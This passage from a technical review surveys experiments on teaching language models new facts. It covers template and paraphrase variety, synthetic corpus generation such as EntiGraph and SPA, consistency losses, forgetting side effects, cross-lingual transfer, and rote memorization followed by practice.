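For 1,000 capitals, this makes

$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

training examples. At roughly 12 tokens each, one pass covers about 120,000 tokens, which is a very small training run. Writing the templates takes a person a few minutes. If a language model rewrote every fact separately instead, it would have to write nine new versions of each original statement, or 9,000 in total. Two checks per version would add 18,000 more requests, plus one for every disagreement. All of these counts assume that every fact has to appear in every wording.

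The developer also needs templates for testing. Setting aside a few of the ten at random would be a mistake, because the training data would probably still contain a near copy of each. For example, the Pythia model trained on five templates recalled almost every capital when the held-out template was close to a training template, but less than a quarter with the two held-out templates that resembled no training template.

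A fair test therefore holds out a whole family of templates, meaning all those with a similar ending, word order or layout. In this example, the developer could hold out every template that puts the country first, such as "Velmora's capital is", and every one that looks like a row in a table. With three templates in each family, the test would have 6,000 prompts. The developer should choose the families before training and report the results for each one separately, because an average would hide a complete failure on one family.

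The same problem arises when a language model writes the questions. If one prompt produces both the training questions and the test questions, they tend to look alike. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their direct questions may overlap with the training data for this reason, and they used the casual questions to check for it.

### Building a large corpus from a few documents

Templates work for lists of facts, but companies more often have documents, such as manuals or reports, that contain many connected facts, each appearing only once. In synthetic continued pretraining, a language model expands these documents into a much larger set of texts, and the developer trains another model on those texts with ordinary next-token prediction.

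*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method in which a language model lists the people, places and other entities in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related. From 265 articles and books totaling 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Llama 3 8B's accuracy without access to the documents rose from 39.3% to 56.2%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts the training time at about 41 hours on eight H100 processors, not counting the generation of the text.

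Tang, Wang and colleagues showed in *SPA* (March 2026) that a simpler procedure does at least as well. They wrote seven prompts, based on study techniques, to have a model explain the key concepts of a text, make a mind map, work out implications, write hard questions with answers, invent a case study, write a discussion between two readers, or explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt produces a seventh of the corpus. In the prompts, they also told the model to keep strictly to the source, to reduce the risk of invented details.

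They tested it on 200 short Wikipedia passages and 974 questions that people had written about them. Qwen2.5-7B generated the text and then trained on it. Each method in the table produced 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. The compression ratio shows how far a sample of the text shrinks when a program compresses it, so a high number means repetitive text:

| Method | Accuracy | Compression ratio |
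|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | |
| SEAL | 74.2% | 19.2 |
| Simple rephrasing | 86.9% | 5.1 |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6% | 9.0 |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 4.2 |
| SPA | 91.3% | 4.4 |

SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, rewarding it when its text improves the other model's answers. This worked well with small amounts of text, but the generator began repeating the same few patterns, and accuracy stopped rising. Active Reading has a model devise study strategies for each document and then apply them. Its score is one point below SPA's, a difference of about ten questions.

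The comparison supports the data explanation, since the most repetitive text gave by far the worst result for the same number of tokens. But variety isn't the only factor. Question-answer pairs were more repetitive than rephrasings and still did slightly better, probably because the test also consisted of questions. The gap between those two methods is less than three points, much smaller than the poor results for articles in Zhao and colleagues' experiments would suggest. With thousands of versions of each passage, even plain rephrasing taught most of the facts.

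Tang and colleagues also compared the prompts with the total fixed at 22 million tokens. Single prompts scored between 79.0% and 85.5%, and all seven together scored 87.7%. With 974 questions, a score near 88% has a standard error of about one point, so the lead over the weaker single prompts is reliable, but the lead over the best one may be due to chance. A subset of the prompts reached 88.2% on these passages but did worse than the full set on the longer documents from the EntiGraph experiment. A mixture tuned on one set of questions may therefore fit only that test.

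The amount of generated text needed depends on the accuracy required. Training on five generated texts per passage gave 58.2% accuracy, 27 gave 70.7%, and 3,200 gave 91.3%, almost equal to the 91.4% that the original model scored with the passage in its prompt. Using 3,200 texts per passage meant about 123,000 tokens of training text per test question, though the passages also contain facts that the test questions didn't cover. Increasing the training text from 22 million to 120 million tokens added less than four points.

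On the longer documents, SPA reached 57.0% with 455 million tokens, about the same as EntiGraph, using a generator that costs roughly one fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. A better generator still raised SPA's score with 27 million tokens, from 52.3% using the cheap model to 55.5% using GPT-4o.

### Penalizing different answers

Instead of relying on varied examples alone, a developer can change the loss so that it penalizes a model for answering paraphrases differently. For a subject $x$ with answer $y$, a trained template $\tau_0$ and a paraphrase $\tau_1$, such a loss has the form

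$$L = -\log P(y \mid \tau_0(x)) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \tau_0(x)) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tau_1(x))\big)$$

The first term trains the model to give the answer. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two wordings, and is zero when the predictions are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

Elazar and colleagues used a loss of this kind in 2021, and Yang and colleagues added it to UniArk. This raised the share of consistent predictions on ParaRel paraphrases only slightly, from 71.3% to between 71.8% and 71.9%, whether they used one, two or five additional templates.

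UniArk itself needs no paraphrases. One part of it trains the model on the same prompt with added prefixes. The other part deals with guesses that come from the template alone. Given "The official language of … is" with no country, a model may already favor English, and this preference can override what it knows about a particular place. UniArk therefore pushes the model to give its $k$ most likely answers equal probability when the subject is missing. With $p_i$ as the probability of answer $i$, the term to minimize is

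$$L_{\text{me}} = \lambda_{\text{me}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is lowest when all the $p_i$ are equal. (Yang and colleagues print the opposite sign, but their text describes this version.)

In tests on BERT-large, UniArk trained only small added layers called adapters. Its special loss raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers, from 24.7 to 28.0 on templates outside the training data, and hardly changed the score on the trained templates. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model scored 28.5 on the same unseen templates, so the loss made up for a weakness of adapters but did not beat the standard method. The tests used facts from pretraining, so they don't show whether such a loss would help a model recall facts it has just learned.

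### Side effects

Teaching a model new facts can damage what it already knows, and rewordings don't reliably prevent this. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 3,000 facts it didn't know. They trained it on questions about these facts, either alone or with added paraphrases or facts the model already knew. With ten paraphrases per fact, ten new facts made 110 training examples.

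To measure damage, they sorted 21,036 questions into those the model answered correctly always, sometimes or never. The table gives the rate at which questions fell to a lower category after training:

| New facts | No additions | One known fact for each | Ten known facts for each | Ten paraphrases of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.158 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
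| 500 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.213 | 0.250 |
| 3,000 | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.149 | 0.253 |

Adding one known fact for each new one reduced the damage in every row. Adding ten paraphrases of each fact increased the damage in every row except the first. The paraphrases themselves may not be the cause, because they made the training set eleven times as large while the number of passes stayed at ten, so training updated the model's weights many more times.

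Adding known facts to the training data also slowed the learning of new ones. When ten known facts were added for each of 3,000 new facts, the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the time available, compared with 99% when paraphrases were added instead. Both scores come from the questions used in training, so they measure how many answers the model memorized, not whether it could recall them when the questions were reworded.

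Training also changed other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell significantly when the researchers added ten paraphrases or ten known facts per new fact. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models trained with paraphrases did better than the others. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or more new facts it almost never declined. Some models also began giving the same answer repeatedly. One that had learned just ten facts answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times in about 210,000 attempts.

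Pletenev and colleagues used a high learning rate and a LoRA rank of 1, and gentler settings might do less harm. Liu and colleagues used a far lower learning rate and taught no new facts. They saw small gains on an unrelated reasoning benchmark after training on all four formats. When the training corpus is large, the usual precaution against forgetting is to mix in general text. The EntiGraph experiment drew 10% of its training batches from ordinary web data for this reason.

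### Facts taught in another language

A translation is also a rewording, but models may hardly benefit from it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in many different documents, between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted the accuracy on each fact $f$ in language $A$ to

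$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f)$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the documents about that fact in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ gives the value of a document in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a thousand Arabic documents about Cultramive help with an English question about as much as nine English ones. A model with 7 billion parameters, about twenty times larger, reached 5.9%.

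This can happen without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and the model shared nothing between them. When they made matching tokens in the two copies share half of their vectors, the ratio rose to 82.7%. For real Arabic, replacing each word with an English counterpart before training raised the ratio to 12.6%.

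English rewordings of a fact share most of their tokens, including the subject's name, which may be part of why varied training in one language works. The experiment covers only pretraining, and a large multilingual model that already connects its languages might transfer a fine-tuned fact between them more easily. Until someone tests that, a developer who needs answers in Arabic should include Arabic examples in the training data and test Arabic as a separate family.

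## Whether every fact must be reworded in training

If every fact needs its own rewordings, varied training takes more work as the number of facts grows. This hardly matters for invented capitals, because a program can fill in the templates, but a company's documents can require thousands of generated texts per passage.

The storage and retrieval explanations have different implications for whether every fact must be reworded in training. If the storage explanation is right, uniform text leaves a fact with no usable link to its subject, so each fact needs its own varied text. New sentences about Velmora can't link another country to its capital. If the retrieval explanation is right, the model only lacks training on certain kinds of request, and training it on those requests for some facts can improve its recall of the rest.

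### Rewording a fraction of the facts

Jang and colleagues tested this by changing how many facts the model saw in more than one template. They took the statement-only Pythia-410M after its first stage and taught it 1,000 new capitals. A fraction of these appeared in all five training templates and the others only as statements. The table gives exact-generation accuracy on 300 of the new capitals:

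| New capitals in five templates | "The capital of X:" | "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.508 | 0.122 |
| 5% | 0.718 | 0.381 |
| 20% | 0.880 | 0.744 |
| 100% | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 5%, as reworded statements instead | 0.062 | 0.003 |

In the rows for 1%, 5% and 20%, none of the 300 tested capitals appeared in the additional templates. Showing the model ten other capitals in five templates raised recall after "The capital of X:" from 2% to 51%. The larger Pythia-1.4B, shown 20% of the capitals in five templates, recalled 83% of the others after a list entry, compared with 4% when it had seen only statements. For facts like these, rewording some in training clearly improves recall of the rest.

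The 100% row instead measures how much a fact gains from being reworded itself. To keep the training sets the same length, the researchers put only 768 of the 1,000 capitals in the five templates, but these included all 300 tested ones. The score was 0.994, compared with 0.977 on the same list entry for the five-template model from the two-stage experiment, whose training reworded only other capitals. A fact's own rewordings therefore added less than two percentage points.

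However, rewording a small share of the facts was not enough for reliable recall. When 200 capitals appeared in five templates, the model missed a quarter of the other capitals if the prompt followed a list entry. The five-template model may have done better because it trained on 1,000 capitals or because that training came first, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Both prompts in the table closely resemble a training template, so the result is weak evidence about less similar prompts such as "X's capital is".

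### The kind of variety

Training on fifty capitals in reworded statements helped far less than training on ten capitals in five templates. The reworded statements included "X's capital is" and "The capital city of X is", which both put "is" before the answer, as the original statement does. In four of the five templates, the answer follows a colon. Adding more statements that put "is" before the answer trains the model on an ending it can already handle, rather than the ending used in the test.

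Jang and colleagues' experiment, which shifted the context state during training, supports this reading. It raised recall after "The capital of X:" to 0.943 without rewording any of the new facts, while putting 20% of them in five templates gave 0.880. A wider range of context states during learning therefore seems to help, and extra sentences are only one way to get it. The researchers scored the reworded statements only on prompts ending in a colon, so rewording could still help with other statements.

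The kind of variety also matters for natural text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the training of OLMo-2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each document, adding nine paraphrases, and rewriting it as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum questions with answers. The amount of text about the documents was the same each time. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about stated facts, in a setup close to its original pretraining:

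| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and the three rewritten kinds | 40.3% |
| Only the three rewritten kinds | 42.3% |

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on paraphrases was hardly better than repeating the originals. Rewriting the documents as new kinds of text gave a clear gain, even though these contained the exact answer phrases less often. The gain was small or absent in a 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size. But when the model had to complete a sentence close to the original, training only on the new kinds of text gave the right ending a lower probability than training on the originals did. Lee and colleagues treated all 36 documents alike, so their experiment shows which rewordings help but not whether some documents need none.

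### Practice on unrelated facts

The practice facts don't have to be capitals. Jang and colleagues gave several copies of Pythia-410M different first stages and then taught each of them the same new capitals as statements:

| First stage | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Other capitals, five templates | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
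| Currencies | 0.900 | 0.987 | 0.944 |
| Wrong capitals | 0.639 | 0.724 | 0.681 |

Practice on currencies worked nearly as well as practice on capitals, so most of what the model learned applies to more than one relation. In the last row, the researchers paired each country with another country's capital. Practice on these false pairs still raised mean recall to 68%, so the gain can't have come from learning true facts about capitals.

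The differences between the last three rows are harder to interpret. The currency set used only statements and labels with values, the set of wrong capitals used only labels, and neither matched the five-template set in size. The lower score for wrong capitals could come from the errors, the single template or the amount of training. The capitals are also invented, so a wrong pair contradicts nothing the model learned in pretraining, and wrong answers about real countries might do more harm.

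Heinzerling and Inui had already found such transfer in RoBERTa, which needed only a few examples in a new wording. But transfer requires the facts to share some part of the model. In the lookup-table model that Li studied, each fact needed five separate edits to cover five wordings.

### People with only one biography

The biographies are harder to explain by retrieval than the capitals. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied biographies of some people could help the model recall facts about others.

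They added 100,000 new people, whom they called celebrities, to the original 100,000, whom they called the minority. Each celebrity had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. Each person in the minority had one, with its sentences in a random order. The researchers trained a model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about celebrities only, and then asked it about the minority. Accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% for a model trained without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

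The gain must come from the celebrities' biographies during pretraining rather than from fine-tuning on questions about celebrities. Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned on questions about half of the minority and tested on the other half, and found a negligible difference. When half of the training text was Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrities' biographies, the model's English improved but it still couldn't answer most of the questions.

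This result contradicts the claim that every fact must be reworded in training. But it supports the retrieval explanation less than it might seem to, because probes showed that including the celebrities in training had changed how the model stored the minority's details, linking them more directly to the names. The result best fits a revised storage explanation, in which a model learns from varied text to attach details to names and then does the same for people described only once in its training text.

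One likely reason is that the same weights process both groups. Once the model has learned from the shuffled celebrity biographies to start from the name, it can do the same for everyone.

The benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, either because the minority's sentences kept a fixed order or because only the minority's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence. When both groups' biographies repeated the name, accuracy on the Llama-written biographies reached 82.2%. Varying the text for some facts therefore helps most when the other facts appear in similar text.

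Varying a person's own biographies still helped. In the earlier experiment, where everyone had five varied biographies, accuracy was 96.6%, about ten points higher than for the minority group in the celebrity experiment. Half of the people in the celebrity experiment had varied biographies, so it also doesn't show whether varying them for only 1% or 5% of people would have been enough.

### Choosing the facts that carry the variety

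If only some facts need to appear as questions, the developer has to choose which ones. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that a poor choice can make a model worse at recalling other facts. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters on questions about either well-known or little-known subjects. Training on little-known subjects lowered accuracy on other questions by 5 to 10%, even though all the training answers were true.

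In a controlled version of the experiment, two training sets used only the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set asked about popular subjects, such as the country of the carmaker Chrysler, and the other asked about obscure ones. None of the test questions had these answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects, 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and 20.1% without fine-tuning.

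Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a transformer that has a single layer. To answer a question, it combines what it has stored about the subject $s$ with what it has stored about the question's wording $p$. Attention determines how much weight each receives. They measure how strongly the subject alone points to the answer $a$ by the fact's salience:

$$S = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

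Here $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, and $W_V$ is the matrix that stores the associations. Each training question then changes the attention matrix $W_{KQ}$ in proportion to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\big(\phi(s) - \phi(p)\big)\,\phi(p)^\top$$

The terms $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measure how much the subject and the wording would each help the model predict the answer. For a well-known fact, the subject helps more, so the first factor is positive and attention moves towards the subject. For a little-known fact, the subject helps little, while the wording at least suggests a plausible guess, such as "actor" for an occupation. The first factor is therefore negative, and attention moves towards the wording.

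The same wording appears in questions about everyone's occupation, so this change reduces attention to every subject in such questions. The model answers wrongly whenever its attention to the subject falls below a threshold proportional to $1/S$. Weakly stored facts have the highest threshold, so they fail first. Experiments with full-sized models agree with this. Llama paid less attention to the subject after training on obscure facts, and its accuracy fell most on less popular test questions.

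Practice should therefore use facts that the model knows well, even if the aim is to improve recall of obscure ones. It can include some obscure facts, since training on a random half of the questions worked almost as well as training on the most popular half.

The variety of answers may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of practice on invented capitals, which the model could not have known beforehand. Each invented capital belongs to one country, so the model could almost never guess it from the wording alone. In the controlled test by Ghosal and colleagues, the wording was enough to predict every training answer. If this explanation is right, practice facts should also have many different answers.

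Later studies differ on the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports the attention account. In its tests, mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, learning new facts reduced attention to people's names, and penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, whether or not the meanings matched.

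Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the damage to interference between similar subjects. They fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned almost none of the new facts but still recalled 93% of the others. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of a transformer, it recalled 78%, the same as when they trained everything. New subjects with ordinary-looking names also caused forgetting, but up to a million subjects named with random codes caused almost none. A general shift of attention away from subjects doesn't easily explain either result. However, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model new facts, whereas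 Ghosal and colleagues studied facts that were rare in pretraining, so both mechanisms may be real.

According to both accounts, models should practice on well-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on known facts alone left recall of other known facts at 96%. Jang and colleagues used only invented facts for practice, so researchers still need to test whether familiar ones, such as the capitals of real countries, would prepare a model equally well for new capitals.

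### Large models and natural text

The clearest evidence that rewording some facts improves recall of others comes from small models and artificial text. Developers of large models already reword only part of their data, but their results don't show whether this improves recall of the rest. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), adding rewrites and questions to repeated copies of selected encyclopedia pages raised a factual score from 59.5% to 66.4%. To limit costs, the developers then reworded about 30% of their much larger collection of factual web pages, which raised the score on another benchmark by about three points in a short training run. That gain could come entirely from facts on the reworded pages, or partly from better recall of facts on the other pages.

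To test whether every fact must be reworded, researchers could fine-tune a large model on several thousand natural documents that share no facts and cover events after its original training data ends. They would reword a random 0, 1, 5, 20 or 100% of the documents and repeat the originals as needed to keep the total amount of text equal. They would test only facts from a fixed set of documents that keep their original wording in every condition except the 100% one, using kinds of request that the training data doesn't contain.

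If every fact must be reworded, recall of these facts should stay low until the researchers also reword the documents that contain them. Recall should rise at 1% or 5%, as it did for the capitals, if rewording some facts helps the model recall the rest. The researchers could also try rewording only documents of a different kind, such as court opinions when the test is about sports reports. The celebrity result suggests that this would help less, but the transfer from currencies to capitals suggests that it might work almost as well.

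## Whether more repetition of one wording helps

If a developer rewords only some of the facts, the model learns the rest from a single wording, and the developer must decide how often to repeat it. Experiments on whether more repetition helps seem to conflict. In one set, models that had memorized facts more thoroughly recalled them better when the prompt was reworded. In others, further repetition made almost no difference.

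### Memorizing pairs before learning what they mean

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated memorizing a fact from learning any way of asking for it. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as author, capital and mother, and gave each relation a new, meaningless token as a placeholder. In the memorization phase, the model learned that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross from a line containing only "Gene Finley", the placeholder and "Cody Ross".

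In the practice phase, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary prompts for some of the memorized pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested it with ten held-out templates per relation, including on pairs it had been trained on only with the placeholder.

After 20 passes over the pairs, the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, recalled every answer after the placeholder but only 36% of the answers with the held-out templates. One pass of practice on half of the pairs, in a single template, raised its recall of the other half to 76%. Seven other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

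These scores are probably generous. Wu and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it, whereas Jang and colleagues required the continuation to begin with the answer. After the memorization phase, the model produced the right answer every time it received only the subject's name, although it gave that answer almost no probability as the next words. It may have written the placeholder itself and continued from there. After practice, it also gave the memorized answer in 26% of cases when small talk about the weather or weekend plans followed the name, up from 3%. On the held-out templates, the improvement from practice is real but looks smaller by other measures. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.01 to 0.18, and accuracy in choosing among 100 candidates rose from 35% to 57%.

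A second practice template helped more than additional practice facts. With 50 pairs per relation, accuracy was 76% with one template and 93% with two. With all 100 pairs and one template, it was 79%.

The model could also answer when the experimenters translated the questions into German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese, but not when they translated the names as well. Training had made recall less dependent on the question's wording, but the model still needed the subject's original name.

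### How deep the memorization has to be

To find out whether repetition itself contributed, Wu and colleagues varied the number of passes in the memorization phase and kept the practice the same. These are the results for 100 facts about authors, with 50 pairs and one template in the practice phase:

| Passes over the pairs | Recall after the placeholder | Recall with held-out templates, after practice | Probability of the right answer with held-out templates |
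|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The model recalled every pair after six passes, but four more passes improved its later recall in new wordings. Ten further passes raised only the probability it assigned to the right answer.

More memorization passes helped most when there was little practice. Increasing the passes from 5 to 20 raised Llama 2 7B's recall with held-out templates from 0.44 to 0.81 when practice used a single pair, and from 0.77 to 0.87 when it used 50 pairs.

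Wu and colleagues conclude that one pair and one template are enough. Qwen scored 76% on the held-out templates after eight passes over a single pair. That figure is for the author relation, which seems easier than the others, since practice on ten pairs gave only 58% to 64% averaged over all five relations.

Wu and colleagues also examined the hidden state at the placeholder, which is the context state here because the answer comes next. Practice raised its average cosine similarity to the states for the held-out templates from 0.58 to 0.71, while its similarity to the states for small talk stayed at 0.50. Jang and colleagues also found more similar context states in the model that had practiced five templates. Wu and colleagues did not alter the states, so we can't tell from their measurements whether this similarity causes the recall.

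The states at the placeholders also clustered by relation. Average similarity was higher within a relation than between relations, by 0.058 in the original model, 0.191 after 20 passes and 0.258 after practice. Each relation has its own placeholder, so part of this separation may reflect the different tokens rather than anything the model learned about the relations.

Wu and colleagues warn that later training can also give memorized facts a harmful meaning.

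### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen directly on ordinary templates, without placeholders. The table compares the two methods on held-out templates. The token counts cover all five relations, and each relation has 100 facts:

| Training | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One template, 4 passes | 44,000 | 0.419 |
| One template, 6 passes | 66,000 | 0.553 |
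| One template, 10 passes | 110,000 | 0.524 |
| Ten templates, 1 pass | 239,000 | 0.912 |
| Placeholder, 10 passes, then one template for all facts | 111,000 | 0.792 |
| Placeholder, 10 passes, then ten templates for 10 facts per relation | 124,000 | 0.888 |
| Placeholder, 10 passes, then ten templates for all facts | 349,000 | 0.948 |

Repeating one ordinary template helped at first, but accuracy stopped rising after six passes. When each fact was presented ten times, accuracy was 52% after ten passes over one template and 91% after one pass over ten templates. The ten templates are longer on average, so training on them also used about twice as many tokens.

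Memorizing with the placeholder and then practicing one template once gave 79% accuracy, using about as many tokens as ten passes over that template. Repeating the practice on all the facts didn't help. Accuracy was 76% after four passes, so the useful repetition was in the memorization phase.

The method's main practical advantage is that it needs only a few reworded facts. With 10 of the 100 facts per relation reworded, it was nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning with all 100 reworded, and it used about half the tokens. However, the scores with ten templates may be too high, because the researchers split GPT-4's rewordings at random between training and testing, so the training set may contain near copies of the test templates.

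Repetition can also make a model worse at other tasks. Qwen's score on the MMLU exam benchmark fell from 0.39 to 0.33 after the memorization phase, then returned to 0.40 after one pass of practice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that earlier research consistently finds more verbatim memorization when training text repeats, and that too much repetition can harm a model's general performance.

### Repetition without practice

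Jang and colleagues tested whether their statement-only Pythia-410M had simply not trained long enough. They extended the run from 1,200 updates to 4,800, so that the model met each capital about 44 times instead of eleven. In a separate run, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained until recall in the trained wording was about as good as before, in case large updates had caused the failure:

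| Prompt | 1,200 updates | 4,800 updates | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (trained) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| "- Capital of X is" | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.699 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With four times as much training, recall after the list entry was still zero in all eight runs. The only visible gains were two or three percentage points on other prompts. Measured by ranking, the gap between the trained wording and the list entry had grown as the model learned the capitals.

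O'Neill and colleagues ran a similar control, using LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on one fact in two fixed formats and extending the training from 24 steps to 192. Accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high, so the model could still handle rewording after the extra repetition. Longer training gave no consistent improvement on questions that required the model to use the fact, such as how to melt solid Zorvathine. This comparison relies on a single training run and could have missed a small effect.

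The researchers then kept the training at 192 steps but replaced the repeated statements with 24 different recall and restatement prompts. The gap between lenient and strict grading fell from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. This gap is large when a model can state a fact but not answer the question. Too little change to the weights probably doesn't explain the weaker result with repetition, because in the 24-step runs, repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples did.

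### Copies and paraphrases during pretraining

Fine-tuning usually repeats facts within a short time. In pretraining, a model may process a lot of other text before a fact recurs, so forgetting matters more. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied this by resuming the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model, and inserting passages about fictional subjects into its usual data. A passage appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either as an exact copy or in a new paraphrase each time. Training then continued without the passages.

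The researchers measured the log probability of the last few words of test sentences. Some of these sentences were taken directly from the passages, some were paraphrased, and others combined information from several sentences. On all three kinds, training on copies of a passage produced a larger immediate gain than training on paraphrases, but the model also lost that gain faster. After 2,000 updates, the two methods had reached a similar level.

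To measure forgetting, they calculated how much of the gain remained $t$ updates after its peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the tested words, and $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is its value before the model first met the passage. The retained share falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

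$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. These are the values at three points in pretraining:

| Text processed before the test | Original sentence: copies / paraphrases | Paraphrased sentence: copies / paraphrases | Combined information: copies / paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion tokens | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
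| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

At the first two points, the model forgot faster after training on copies than after training on paraphrases. At the last point, it forgot paraphrased sentences at the same rate after either kind of training, but forgot combined information faster after training on paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore has a modest advantage that is not entirely consistent.

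Chang and colleagues provide weaker evidence against repetition than the experiments on capitals do. Training on ten copies eventually raised the probability of paraphrased sentences about as much as training on ten paraphrases did. But some of those test sentences stay close to the original. One keeps the original order, with the answer still at the end, though most of the words change. A higher probability also doesn't mean the model would produce the answer if asked.

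The result still seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, who found a large benefit from varied biographies. Lee and colleagues attribute the conflict to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. In their experiments, paraphrasing helped only with smaller batches, and Chang and colleagues used large ones in their main comparison. Lee and colleagues also found that extra copies of the original documents slightly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on stated facts, from 38.0% to 39.9%. Rewriting the documents as new kinds of text gave the same accuracy without extra copies.

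### How repetition and practice may work together

Most of these results are compatible if repetition strengthens the stored pair and practice teaches the model to retrieve it in response to other requests. That would explain why Pythia's additional updates, which contained no such practice, had no effect on the list entry.

Wu and colleagues tested this directly, though only for pairs joined by a placeholder. They varied the number of passes while keeping the practice the same, and found better recall even for pairs that were not in the practice. Their results also show that practice can work after a model has learned the facts, whereas Jang and colleagues had given it only before or alongside them. The model could also answer ordinary questions about new pairs that Wu and colleagues taught it after the practice, using the same placeholders.

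For facts learned from ordinary sentences, the explanation is still a conjecture. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used a normal template instead of the placeholder in the memorization phase. The model could then learn to answer in a second template, but it got worse at answering in the first, and its accuracy on held-out templates fell noticeably. Practice in one new template may therefore replace the old wording instead of making recall more general. When they left out the placeholder and trained the model on bare pairs of names, practice didn't improve its accuracy on held-out templates.

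The model also matters. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same model that recalled 60% of the capitals after a list entry without any practice. Pythia might need more practice, or a different kind. Giving Pythia the same practice with list entries after 1,200 and after 4,800 updates would also test the role of repetition. If repetition strengthens the stored pairs, the model with more updates should recall more of the other capitals.

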